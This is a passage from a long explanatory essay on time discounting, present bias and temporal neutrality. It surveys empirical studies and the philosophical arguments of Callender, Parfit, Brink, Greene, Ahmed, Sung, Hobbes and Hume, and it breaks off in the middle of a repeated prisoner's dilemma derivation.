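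Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the difference between money and other rewards but disagree about how strong present bias is. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between dates, and put the average β between 0.95 and 0.97. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang included more kinds of study and found averages of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish strong effects, and correcting for this raised their overall estimate to 0.87. The average person therefore seems to have some present bias, but probably less than the 0.7 in the examples above implies.

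In 2022, Kai Ruggeri and an international team published a survey in which 13,629 people in 61 countries made hypothetical choices between sums of money at different dates. The team found the familiar inconsistencies in discounting everywhere, not only in rich countries. People were more inclined to take money early in countries with high inflation or great inequality. Some of this impatience may be sensible, since inflation is a good reason to want money sooner.

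Part of the hyperbolic pattern probably comes from the difficulty of working out what a delay is worth, rather than from impatience or temptation. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea asked people to value delayed payments, and then to value payments with no delay. In the second task, the money shrank by a fixed percentage several times, and people received what was left immediately. Correct arithmetic would give an exponential curve, whatever people's attitude to time. But their answers fell too fast over the first few steps and too slowly after that, much as they did for real delays. People who made larger errors in this task also looked more hyperbolic in the first one. Difficulty with the calculation can't easily explain why students who had already agreed to transcribe Greek letters wanted to do fewer of them on the day.

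### Asking twice

Thaler's pattern has another weakness as evidence of inconsistency, since people gave both answers at the same time. Callender explains the problem using three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy defined. They are easiest to understand as comparisons between three questions:

1. Today, would you rather have $100 today or $110 tomorrow?
2. Today, would you rather have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days?
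3. When day 30 comes, would you rather have $100 that day or $110 the next?

Stationarity means giving the same answer to questions 1 and 2, consistency means giving the same answer to 2 and 3, and invariance means giving the same answer to 1 and 3. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

Suppose a woman chooses $100 in the first question and $110 in the second. She has violated stationarity, but she hasn't changed her mind. If she still waits for the $110 on day 30, she has kept to her plan but violated invariance. The reason may be that today is the day before payday and day 30 isn't. She has reversed her preference only if she takes the $100 on day 30. Most experimenters never ask the third question, so they can't tell whether she would keep to her plan or reverse her preference.

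Wendy Janssens and colleagues twice offered people in rural Nigeria choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. About 43% changed their minds about the same pair of rewards, but only about half of those had also violated stationarity. People who changed their minds without violating it tended to be short of money after an unexpected fall in income. A farmer who planned to wait for the larger sum and then lost part of his income had a good reason to take the smaller sum now.

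### The marshmallow test

Performance on the best-known test of patience also depends on people's circumstances. Around 1970, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues began leaving young children alone with a treat. Children who waited for the researcher to return got a larger reward than those who gave up. In later studies, the children who had waited longest did better at school and coped better with stress as teenagers. Many people concluded that self-control in early childhood shapes a person's life.

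Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan tried to replicate this in 2018 with 918 children. Their group was larger and more varied than Mischel's, in which many families had some link to Stanford University. Waiting at age four still predicted school achievement at fifteen, but the relationship was about half as strong. It shrank by another two-thirds when the researchers compared children with similar families, homes and early abilities. Some of those early abilities may involve self-control, so this adjustment could hide a real effect. But in 2024 Watts, Duncan and two colleagues followed up 702 of the participants at age 26 and found that the test didn't reliably predict how they were doing as adults.

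A child may also have a good reason not to wait if she doubts the adult's promise. In 2013 Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin gave 28 children an art project and promised to fetch better materials. The researcher brought the materials to half of the children, but came back to the other half empty-handed and apologised. Then each child took the marshmallow test. Those who had received the materials waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited 3. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the second. The groups were small, but the difference was large and the researchers had assigned the children at random, so how long a child waits depends partly on whether she believes the adult.

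Callender points out that the marshmallow test doesn't measure discounting, because nobody tells the children how long the wait will be. A child who has waited ten minutes may reasonably think that the researcher isn't coming back soon. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argue that taking the smaller treat is often the rational response to this uncertainty.

### Whether a constant rate is rational

After Strotz, economists came to treat constant discounting as a requirement of rationality. Their main argument is another money pump. Suppose the woman with a β of 0.7 is due to receive 100 units on day 30. Today a dealer offers her 110 on day 31 instead. She values the 100 at 70 and the 110 at 77, so she pays him 5 units for the swap. On day 30 he offers to swap back, and she pays another 5 because she now values the 100 at its full amount and the 110 still at 77. She ends up with the 100 units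 she was originally due, but has paid the dealer 10.

As with the professor's three contracts, she can avoid this loss by looking ahead. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will swap back, so she refuses to pay for the first swap. But the dealer can still make money from her by offering the first swap for free, together with a contract that forbids her to swap back, and charging her 5 for the contract. She accepts because she knows that she would otherwise take his second offer on day 30, even though turning it down would get her the 110 without paying anything.

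Strotz didn't think this made her irrational. He wrote that there is "nothing patently irrational" about being in conflict with oneself over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account. He thought it would be irrational to obey an old plan just because it was once the best. In his view, "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Paying for the contract is then like putting a lock on the fridge because of a greedy flatmate. This justifies her choices on each day, but only if we treat her as several people. Anyone who judges her as one person, who will receive either 100 or 110, can reasonably say that she has wasted 5 units.

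Callender adds the familiar objection that most people never meet anyone able to exploit them in this way. The inconsistency may also be tiny. Someone who discounts by 5% in every period except one, when she discounts by 4.99%, is technically open to exploitation, but calling her irrational for that seems excessive.

He also thinks the demand for consistency is too strong because people change. If a man buys a bright orange car and explains that it's the one he wanted ten years ago, he sounds strange rather than rational. Defenders of consistency could require only that his *ultimate* preference stay the same, such as a preference for whichever car he would most enjoy when he drives it, but economists could then explain away almost any reversal, just as they could if they were free to redescribe options without limit.

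Callender's most persuasive point is that people in uncertain conditions may have good reason to discount at a changing rate. Suppose a stranger promises you a reward. You think there is an even chance that he is completely reliable and an even chance that he has a 50% chance of disappearing each day. The probability that he will still be around tomorrow is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so you should take 100 today over 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 82.5 on average. But if he is still around in 30 days, he is almost certainly reliable. The probability that he will still be around is therefore about 0.5 on both day 30 and day 31, so you should prefer 110 in 31 days (worth about 55) to 100 in 30 days (worth about 50).

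You have now given the two answers that economists usually take as a sign of present bias, even though you care no less about your future. If the stranger is still there on day 30, you will trust him and wait for the 110, as you planned. An economist who saw only the first two answers and recommended training in self-control would be making a mistake. Callender thinks this kind of mistake has a long history. Jevons, Marshall and Strotz all suggested that the poor are impatient because they lack foresight or training, while Irving Fisher admitted that poverty itself can make impatience "partly rational".

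A defender of constant discounting can answer that the stranger's case is about risk, and that the rule applies only to pure time preference. That seems right, but Callender replies that this defence protects the rule by making it very hard to use. Almost every delay brings ageing, uncertainty and changing tastes, and experimenters would have to remove all of them before they could accuse anyone of breaking the rule. He accepts that the rule makes sense for some short-term plans, such as setting an alarm for work tomorrow, because you will be much the same person in the morning and will still need the income.

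Callender has since offered a more sympathetic argument for constant discounting, in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* (2023). Temporal neutrality is the idea that when something happens shouldn't matter in itself. He divides it into two parts. A person is neutral in the *tensed* sense if her preferences don't depend on where "now" is. She then ranks a reward on day 30 against one on day 31 the same way today as she will on day 30, which is consistency. She is neutral in the *tenseless* sense if her preferences don't depend on the calendar date. Her ranking today of a reward today against one tomorrow then matches her ranking on day 30 of a reward that day against one on day 31, which is invariance. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity, which with the usual axioms implies an exponential curve, so a person who is neutral in both senses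 will discount at a constant rate.

Calendar dates do matter to people, as Strotz's champagne example shows. Callender favours a reply by Katie Steele, who would treat birthday champagne as a different good from champagne on any other day. The date then affects what a person gets, and economists can keep it out of the discount function. This leaves consistency as the main point of dispute, and Callender admits that people who change are still a problem for it. He doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive.

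Even if the argument works, it settles only the shape of the discount curve. It allows a discount rate of zero, but also a weekly discount factor of 0.5. The woman who would rather have 10 units of welfare today than 100 in four weeks is neutral in both of Callender's senses, although most people would find it odd to call her that. To exclude her, he considers a stricter condition, under which the delay between two outcomes can't matter either. Someone who meets it and prefers a red car to a blue one must prefer the red car even if the blue one would arrive today and the red one in a hundred years. Callender suspects that nobody can argue for a rate of zero without giving up the Humean view, common among economists, that we can criticise a person's preferences only for conflicting with one another.

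## Prudence and equal concern for one's whole life

The woman who would rather have 10 units of welfare today than 100 in four weeks makes plans and keeps to them, so an economist can't accuse her of inconsistency. Most philosophers would call her irrational anyway, because they think she should care equally about every part of her life. Sidgwick gave the best-known statement of this principle, temporal neutrality: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

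### What temporal neutrality allows

The words "as such" allow some unequal treatment. Sidgwick accepted that we can reasonably prefer a present good because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than a week now because we may have greater means or capacity for happiness by then. A student who is ill this term might save her money for next year, when she will enjoy spending it more. In both cases every unit of welfare has the same weight, and only the amount a person can expect varies.

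Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, adds a case that Sidgwick didn't consider. Some people think a life that begins badly and ends well is better than one with the same joys and sorrows in the opposite order. Someone who believes this can save the good things for last without breaking the principle of equal concern, since in her view the order makes her whole life better. Brink doesn't defend the belief, but thinks equal concern can justify unequal treatment, as when a parent who cares equally about two children spends more on the one with a serious disability.

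Hedonists and desire theorists can both accept temporal neutrality, because it concerns only how a person's good is spread over time. Unselfish people can accept it too. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare whoever gets it, gives welfare today no more weight than welfare next year. Prudence is the special case in which a person applies this neutrality to her own life.

### Whether a later gain makes up for a loss now

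Temporal neutrality can require sacrifices, which Brink justifies by appeal to compensation. A woman who spends an hour in the dentist's chair to avoid a week of toothache next year is compensated for that hour. A utilitarian would also put her through it to spare a stranger the toothache. Nozick objected to such trades between people because each person has only one life, and the one who makes the sacrifice gets no greater good in return. Brink argues that compensation is automatic within a single life, because the same person makes the sacrifice and benefits from it.

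Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, accepts temporal neutrality but thinks this argument assumes its own conclusion. Suppose a near-biased woman gives benefits next month half the weight of benefits today. If she gives up 10 units now to get 15 then, the 15 count for only 7.5 to her, which is too little to make up for the 10. Brink can reply that 15 is more than 10, but she already knows that and wants to know why the later units should count in full. Similarly, a father can admit that a stranger's child would gain more from his money than his own child would, and still think he should spend it on his own.

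Dorsey uses the same comparison to argue that near bias can be permissible. Most of us think we have stronger reasons to help people we have close bonds with, like friends and family. A person may also have closer bonds with herself next year than with herself at eighty, because next year she will still be working on the projects she cares about today. If bonds justify partiality between people, perhaps they also justify it within a life. Near bias would then be permissible for people who have such bonds, but not required.

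Podgorski doubts that the reasons for favouring friends and family also justify favouring our nearer future selves over later ones. We may owe our parents gratitude for raising us, but our future selves haven't done anything for us yet. Friends share a past, but a woman shares her past as much with herself at eighty as with herself next year. Dorsey could say that caring more about someone is enough to justify favouring them. But if "caring" just means giving someone's interests more weight, the same argument would justify favouring anyone with green eyes. If it means something like love, it isn't obvious that people love the person they will be next year more than the person they will be in old age.

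### Pain on a future Tuesday

To show what he thought was wrong with near bias, Parfit (1995) compared it with an imaginary attitude he called Future Tuesday Indifference. When a man with this attitude is in pain on a Tuesday, he minds it as much as anyone would. But he doesn't care at all about pain on any *future* Tuesday, so on Sunday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows exactly how painful the agony will be.

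The usual explanation of what is wrong with him is that his preference is arbitrary. Adapted to his case, the argument that Podgorski examines has two premises about reasons and one about the man:

1. A rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. Whether a pain comes on a Tuesday or a Wednesday is an arbitrary difference.
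3. The man's preferences depend on this difference.
4. Therefore, his preferences are irrational.

We can turn this into an argument against near bias by replacing the days of the week with "sooner" and "later". The argument relies only on the claim that distance in time gives no reason to care less, so it applies even though a near-biased person's concern usually fades gradually, with no sudden gap like the one between Monday and Tuesday.

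The first premise is more contentious than it looks. It allows people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, because liking the taste is a reason. But followers of Hume think there are no reasons for our basic preferences, so a preference can't be irrational for lacking one. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan calls the premise an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski objects that someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason isn't contradicting herself. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson take a less radical view than Hume's. They think that some grounds for a preference are neutral, counting neither for nor against it, and that a rational person may act on them, just as we may do anything that no moral reason forbids.

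A critic can also attack the second premise. If satisfying a person's desires is good for him, the man's odd desire gives him a reason to have his pain on Tuesday. It is strange for a desire to justify itself like this, but desire theorists' usual restrictions don't exclude the man's desire, since it concerns his own life and he would keep it if he were fully informed.

The argument therefore works only if rational people must want what is valuable, and if what is valuable doesn't depend too much on what they happen to want. Podgorski says we can either conclude that the man may be rational after all or, as Parfit did, take his obvious irrationality as evidence against theories that imply he is rational. The second response seems better in the man's case. But most of us are less sure that someone who wants her holiday soon is irrational, and a theory can imply that he is irrational without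 implying that she is. To show that she is too, a defender of the theory still has to show that nearness is as poor a reason for a preference as the name of a day.

Calling the man irrational because he prefers what is worse for him would also make it irrational to give up one's own good for someone else's. If we require only *some* concern for one's own welfare, the man may meet that requirement, because he can care about both his welfare and Tuesdays. We could say that he lacks "prudential rationality", which by definition concerns only a person's own good. But Podgorski replies that we could just as easily invent "Monday-prudential rationality", which concerns only what happens to a person on Mondays. We would still need to explain why anyone should care about the first and not the second.

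### One cookie now or two tomorrow

In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Preston Greene argues that we should give up the economists' usual position, which allows discounting only at a constant rate. A researcher offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow, and you take the one now, mainly because you can eat it sooner. Then she offers you one cookie in seven days or two in eight, and you choose the two.

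| Position | Where you went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Time neutralist | In the first choice, because you gave weight to nearness itself |
| Social scientist | In the second choice, because you will want to reverse it in a week |
| Permissivist | Nowhere |

Greene thinks the middle position is unstable. If it is rational for different people to discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person must always stick to the same rate. A person who discounts steeply at a constant rate never sets her alarm to go running, while a hyperbolic discounter sets it and then ignores it, so neither gets any exercise. Greene suspects that economists disliked both kinds of behaviour all along, but that once they stopped criticising what people want, they could object only to inconsistency.

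According to Greene, anyone who refuses to criticise the content of preferences should be a permissivist, and anyone willing to criticise it should require a discount rate of zero. A near-biased person prefers a life that she herself expects to be worse, and does so for an arbitrary reason. If we are ever going to criticise what someone wants, Greene thinks, this is the place to start. (Greene has one reservation, about people who live forever. If an immortal could always get a better treat by waiting another day, complete patience would mean never having one, so a very slight near bias might be reasonable.)

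Greene argues that Callender's point about ageing and the other changes that come with delay doesn't excuse near bias, because a bad reason is still bad when you also have good ones. Suppose you prefer a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to give you food poisoning. Your preference doesn't become rational if you add that the shop is also cheaper. Similarly, you may want one cookie now partly because tomorrow's may be stale, but if you also want it because you would get it sooner, we can still ask whether that part of your reasoning makes sense.

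This answers Callender, but it doesn't show that everyone who criticises preferences must require zero discounting. Lowry and Peterson agree that the chance of food poisoning is a bad ground for choosing a shop, but they think nearness in time is a neutral one. Greene needs an argument against holding both views, and mainly offers the intuition that nearness is arbitrary.

### Why me, and why not now?

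A rational egoist has particular difficulty criticising near bias. Parfit calls rational egoism the self-interest theory, which holds that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) asks what a believer in this theory could say to Proximus, an imaginary man who often puts off pain although he knows this will make it much worse. Proximus is thinking clearly and does not regret being this way.

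Parfit thinks that by far the best objection to near bias is that a pain won't hurt any less because it is further off. But an egoist can't use this objection against Proximus, because a pain won't hurt any less for being someone else's either. If the egoist may consider *who* will feel a pain, Proximus can ask why he may not consider *when* it will be felt. The egoist might answer that a stranger's pain won't hurt Proximus at all, whereas his own later pain will. Parfit replies that this shows only that differences between people aren't the same as differences between times, not that one kind matters and the other doesn't.

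Egoists therefore have opponents on both sides.

| Theory | Does it matter whose good or aims? | Does it matter when? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutralism, such as utilitarianism | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

An egoist has to explain to a neutralist why he favours himself, and to a present-aim theorist why he doesn't favour the present. Whatever he says to one seems to help the other. Sidgwick had already noticed that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, others may ask why they should give up a present pleasure for a future one. Thomas Nagel used the parallel to argue for altruism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He thought that people who ignore their future fail to see the present as just one time among others, and that egoists fail to see themselves as just one person among others.

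Parfit (1984) developed the opposite challenge in *Reasons and Persons*, which describes three versions of the present-aim theory. On the instrumental version, you have most reason to do what would best fulfil your present desires. On the deliberative version, the desires that count are those you would have now if you knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. On the critical version, some desires are irrational and give you no reason to act, while there may be others that every rational person must have.

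On the instrumental version, a man who has no interest today in a good pension has no reason to start paying into one, unless it serves something else he wants. On the deliberative version, he has a reason only if clear thinking would make him care. A believer in the critical version could say that the man is rationally required to care about his old age, whatever he feels now. So someone can reject the self-interest theory and still call gross imprudence irrational. Unlike an egoist, she can also allow him to put something else first, for example by spending his savings on making a film that he knows will leave him worse off.

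Parfit has a second argument for anyone who insists that timing never matters. You wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you have had your operation. Surgeons do it without anaesthetic and then give patients a drug to make them forget it. The nurse says that you either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope for the first, although it means a life with nine more hours of pain.

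If that isn't irrational, timing can matter, and the egoist has to explain why it doesn't matter in the case of Proximus. It's hard to justify caring less about the past by saying that we can't change it, because a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon, and can do nothing about it, doesn't feel as if it were already over. Many philosophers call near bias irrational but accept a bias towards the future, partly because they assume that the two have different causes. Latham and colleagues tested that assumption and found it unwarranted. An egoist could instead condemn both biases, but he would then have to tell the patient to hope for an operation this afternoon.

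Brink thinks compensation explains why egoists treat times and people differently. If I give something up now for a larger gain later, I am compensated, but if the gain goes to you, I am not, unless you return the favour. Someone could object that my present self bears the loss and my later self gets the benefit. Brink replies that a momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or receive anything. Longer stretches of a life overlap, so we couldn't say which one to compensate. The woman from 30 to 40, for example, overlaps with the woman from 29 to 41 and countless others. Brink compares these stretches to the strands of a rope. We can pick out the strands, but we notice the rope. A whole life is never present when somebody makes a decision, but a person can still act for it, as a few officials can act for a nation without its whole population present.

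This seems a good defence for egoists against the charge that they have no principled reason to stop where they do. It is less useful against Proximus. He can agree that he is one person from birth to death and will be the one who suffers, and still not care much about that future suffering.

### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit also suggested that weaker psychological connections to our distant future, rather than its distance in time, can make it rational to care less about it. He distinguished two psychological relations between a person and her later self. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember little of being 20, but she remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 20. Connectedness comes in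 degrees and usually weakens over the years, and Parfit thought it was one of our grounds for special concern about our own future.

The resulting discount rate would correspond only roughly to distance in time. Podgorski imagines someone who expects a hormonal disturbance to change his personality for a week before he returns to normal. He would be more closely connected to himself next month than to himself next week, so on this view he could care more about how he fares next month.

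Brink objects that the view would weaken an addict's reasons to give up drugs. If quitting changes her enough, she would be doing it for someone to whom she has only loose ties, yet improving oneself is a standard example of prudence. Parfit could answer that people stay connected with their later selves through changes they bring about themselves, a point Brink also makes. An addict who decides to quit, and does, is connected with her later self by the intention she carried out.

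Brink's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the woman at 80 is as much a part of her whole life as the woman at 50, however weak her ties to the woman at 20. Parfit had compared this with saying that all our relatives are equally our relatives, which doesn't give a cousin as strong a claim to our estate as our children have. Brink thinks the right comparison is with property that belongs to the whole extended family, where equal treatment seems fair. But whether a life belongs to all its stages in this way is close to the question in dispute.

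The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines that you are 20 and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, happy overall, but would erase your memories and completely change your character and values. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational, and he explains this doubt by the weak ties between you and the person who would exist after the treatment.

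Podgorski would take the treatment, and suggests that people who wouldn't may care about projects and people they would forget, without discounting the later person's pleasure. To test this, Podgorski describes Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will change his personality and block his memories for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two if he has it under the pill's influence. If weak ties to a later self were a good reason to turn down decades of happiness, they would also be a good reason to choose the two hours, but it seems clear that Jekyll should choose one. Weak ties may affect whether we should promote a later self's projects, but they don't seem to make its pain matter less.

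### Trading with a fading self

Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that Parfit's kind of discounting would also let other people exploit us, because different ties fade at different speeds. In a deliberately extreme example, Alice loses half her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits every day. If both count equally, her ties to her future self weaken by 35% on the first day and by a smaller percentage each day after that.

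| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Average | Share of the previous day's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 44.5% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 31.9% | 0.72 |

The fast-fading memories soon disappear, leaving mostly traits, so Alice's ties to later days weaken more slowly. If she cares about each day in proportion to her ties to it, she doesn't discount at a constant rate, so she may later reverse her plans.

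Ahmed exaggerates further to show what can go wrong. On Monday, Alice counts a unit of welfare on Thursday as worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, with both days closer, she counts it as worth only 0.2. She starts with 60 units due on each of those two days.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade: 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
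| After Tuesday's trade: 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

She willingly makes both trades and ends up with less on both days. Foresight doesn't help her. If she refused Monday's trade, she would still accept Tuesday's and end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, which on Monday she likes even less than 50 and 50.

With the weights in the first table, the damage would be much smaller. A dealer who moved 20 of Alice's Thursday units back and forth could gain at most about 0.6 of a unit. Ahmed also admits that real memories and traits last much longer than hers. The argument assumes, too, that she discounts in the same way on Monday and Tuesday. If she grew more patient at the right rate, nobody could exploit her. Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory because it is hard to see why having lived longer should affect how much she cares about next week. Podgorski replies that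 rationality may permit the change even if she has no reason for it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that she might also expect her ties to fade faster in some weeks than in others.

Pettigrew doesn't accept that Alice's openness to exploitation proves her preferences irrational. Her *choices* were worse than refusing both trades, by her own standards on either day, but there may be no other *preferences* that would always serve her better by those standards. If she were temporally neutral, she would avoid the dealer's trap, but she would also turn down 5 units today for 10 next month, which a steep discounter would consider a bad decision. Ahmed has shown that caring in proportion to one's ties can leave a person worse off. Showing that nobody can rationally accept that loss would take a further argument.

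### The Russian nobleman

Ties to a later self may seem most important when our values change. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

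Does prudence require him to give equal weight to what he will want in middle age? The gift is for the peasants' benefit, so the question concerns his own good only if living by one's values is part of a good life. If it is, he has to decide whether to live by the values he holds now or those he will hold in middle age.

Nagel doubted that the nobleman could use prudence to decide what to do. A prudent person promotes whatever he will have reason to want, but the nobleman now thinks the principles he expects to hold later are pernicious. Nagel couldn't see how expecting to hold them gives the nobleman any grounds for judging what he will really have reason to do. If it doesn't, the requirement of prudence may not apply to him.

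Pettigrew would let someone give less weight to a future self who doesn't share their values. Critics of utilitarianism say that it alienates people from their own projects and friendships by making them serve the general good. Pettigrew thinks temporal neutrality can similarly alienate us by making us serve future selves whose beliefs and values we don't share.

Podgorski thinks this is the wrong remedy for alienation, because having to drop your projects for people exactly like you would be just as alienating. You need permission to treat your *present projects* as special, which is different from caring less about a future self in general. Suppose that in twenty years you will still love philosophy but will also have taken up underwater hockey, which now strikes you as pointless. You might reasonably do nothing for the hockey and still buy philosophy books for your old age. The young nobleman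 can likewise refuse to help the landowner he may become and still look after his teeth, since he will want to avoid toothache whatever his politics.

Brink's advice depends on what the nobleman's ideals are worth. His future values depend partly on what he does now, so he may be able to avoid the conflict by living in a way that keeps him a socialist. If he can't, and only one set of ideals is worth having, he should act on that one. If both are worthless, he should look for better ones. If both are good, he should try to leave room for both, like a young athlete who trains hard but doesn't ruin her health or her chances of another career. Where no compromise is possible, he could settle for modest success in both or toss a coin to choose one.

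Brink's approach avoids the odd result that the nobleman must keep his land merely because he will be greedy later. But the nobleman can follow it only if some ideals are better than others, whatever he thinks of them, and a follower of Hume would deny that. Even someone who accepts that some ideals are better may be unable to tell which of his own are. Brink admits that it may then be sensible for that person, given what he knows, to do something he doesn't in fact have most reason to do.

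### Saving for old age or giving it away

Near-biased people may owe more to strangers than prudent people do. In *Time Bias and Altruism* (*Mind*, 2025), Sung argues that they face moral pressure to give away money they would otherwise have put into long-term savings.

The argument starts from a limit on how far we may favour ourselves over strangers. Suppose a woman may count her own present welfare at most ten times as heavily as a stranger's. Suppose also that she is near-biased and counts her welfare in thirty years at a twentieth of her welfare now. Even if she favours herself as much as she is allowed to, a benefit to herself in thirty years counts half as much as an equal benefit to a stranger today, so she should help the stranger. If she would still rather keep the benefit for her old age, she must be counting the stranger's welfare at less than a twentieth of her own present welfare,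 which is below the permitted tenth.

People with less extreme preferences might never reach the point where a stranger's present counts for more than their own future. But in a 2023 working paper with the same title, Sung explains why even they may have to give something. Most comfortably-off people who give to charity save less rather than stop going to the cinema. The cost therefore falls on their future, which they already discount, and extra money usually does little for someone who will be comfortable anyway. $100 can pay for the six to eight weeks of therapeutic food that a child with severe acute malnutrition needs. Sung thinks this also answers the objection that savings earn interest, since even a larger sum will add little to a comfortable retirement.

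A prudent critic may say that near bias is irrational and that nobody should base their duties on it. Sung replies that the argument depends on whether people *have* the bias, not on whether they should. Someone who discounts her old age can give up either the bias or some of her savings, but she can't say both that her retirement hardly matters when she wants a new car and that it matters enormously when a charity asks for money.

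The philosopher Christian Tarsney raised a more technical difficulty. Someone who already saves exactly as much as her near bias recommends values the last pound she saves as highly as the last pound she spends, so donating from her savings is no easier for her than donating from her spending. Sung answers that many people save more than their near bias recommends because of social expectations. That may be true of some of them. But someone may also have a large pension pot because she cares a good deal about her old age, in which case Sung's argument gives her less reason to donate it. The argument gives no reason to someone who is temporally neutral about her own life, though she may have other reasons to donate.

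## When far-sighted self-interest leads to cooperation

Some writers have hoped that people who looked after their own long-run interests would behave nearly as well as people who cared about each other.

### Tocqueville's small sacrifices

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who travelled around the United States in the early 1830s, wrote in *Democracy in America* that hardly anybody there talked about the beauty of virtue. American moralists said that virtue was useful, and that people who make sacrifices for others need those sacrifices as much as the others do. Montaigne, whom Tocqueville quoted, had already said that if he didn't follow the straight road for its straightness, he would follow it because experience had shown it to be the most useful. But in America the idea was popular with rich and poor alike.

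Tocqueville thought Americans were better than the French at serving their own interests, not that they were less selfish. In his view, Americans gave up some of their interests to save the rest, while the French tried to keep everything and often lost it all.

Tocqueville made modest claims for this doctrine. It produces "no great acts of self-sacrifice", he wrote, but it prompts small acts of self-denial every day. It can't make a man virtuous by itself, but it trains people to be orderly, moderate and far-sighted, and these habits gradually bring them closer to virtue. He thought that if everyone lived by it, there would be fewer heroes and fewer scoundrels. He recommended it because he believed that growing social equality was inevitably turning people towards their own affairs, so moralists could only influence how people understood their interests.

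Tocqueville also noticed that Americans exaggerated their own selfishness. They sometimes helped others on impulse, as people do everywhere, and then said they had done it out of self-interest. They were, he wrote, "more anxious to do honor to their philosophy than to themselves". So some of the good behaviour that Americans credited to enlightened self-interest probably had other causes.

### The Foole and the knave

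Tocqueville declined to go into the moralists' reasons, but Thomas Hobbes had offered some in 1651, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. There he answers the Foole, a character who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make agreements and that breaking one counts as unjust. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, for instance when it wins a man a kingdom and leaves him too powerful to punish.

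Hobbes considers only agreements that the other side has already kept or that a government can enforce. He replies first that a lucky escape doesn't make an act reasonable if you could foresee that it would probably destroy you. Second, nobody can survive without allies when there is no government to protect them. A man who breaks his agreements shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so others will let him into their society only by mistake, and he can't count on their mistakes. Hobbes applies the same reasoning to seizing a throne. A rebel may succeed, but he can't reasonably expect to, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him.

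This is a good argument against open treachery, but if a man cheats in secret, others don't learn that he is a cheat. Suppose a trader can gain £100 by cheating, and would lose £10,000 in business if people found out. On average he comes out ahead if the chance of discovery is below 1%. Hobbes can reply that it is foolish to bet your life on such estimates, but most cheats don't risk their lives, and some know the odds fairly well.

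In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume says that self-interest gives no excuse for preferring vice to virtue, except perhaps in matters of justice. There, a "sensible knave" may agree that society would collapse if nobody respected property, but see that one theft of his won't make it collapse. He accepts honesty as a good general rule, follows it in most cases, and "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

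Hume confessed that anyone who thought this reasoning needed an answer would be hard to satisfy. His main reply is that honest people value peace of mind and a clear conscience more than any profit from cheating. Even a knave who never gets caught has given these up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But this gives a reason for honesty only to people who would feel bad about cheating, so a knave who feels no guilt can keep cheating while agreeing that those people should be honest.

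Hume's other reply, which doesn't depend on conscience, is that knaves plan to cheat only in moderation and in secret, but then a tempting opportunity leads them to take too great a risk and they lose their reputation for good. In modern terms, the knave may be naive about his own present bias. If he expects to misjudge the exceptions to the rule, he might do better to always follow it. That is sensible advice for most people, but not for a knave with good judgement and enough self-control.

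### A game with no known end

Game theorists can work out how much foresight a selfish person needs to cooperate. They imagine two people playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs in each round as in the one-shot game: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other.

Suppose both players follow a strategy that economists call Grim. Each cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects in every later round. Let w be the weight that a player gives to each round compared with the one before. If she keeps cooperating, she can look forward to:

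3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

If she defects now, she gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

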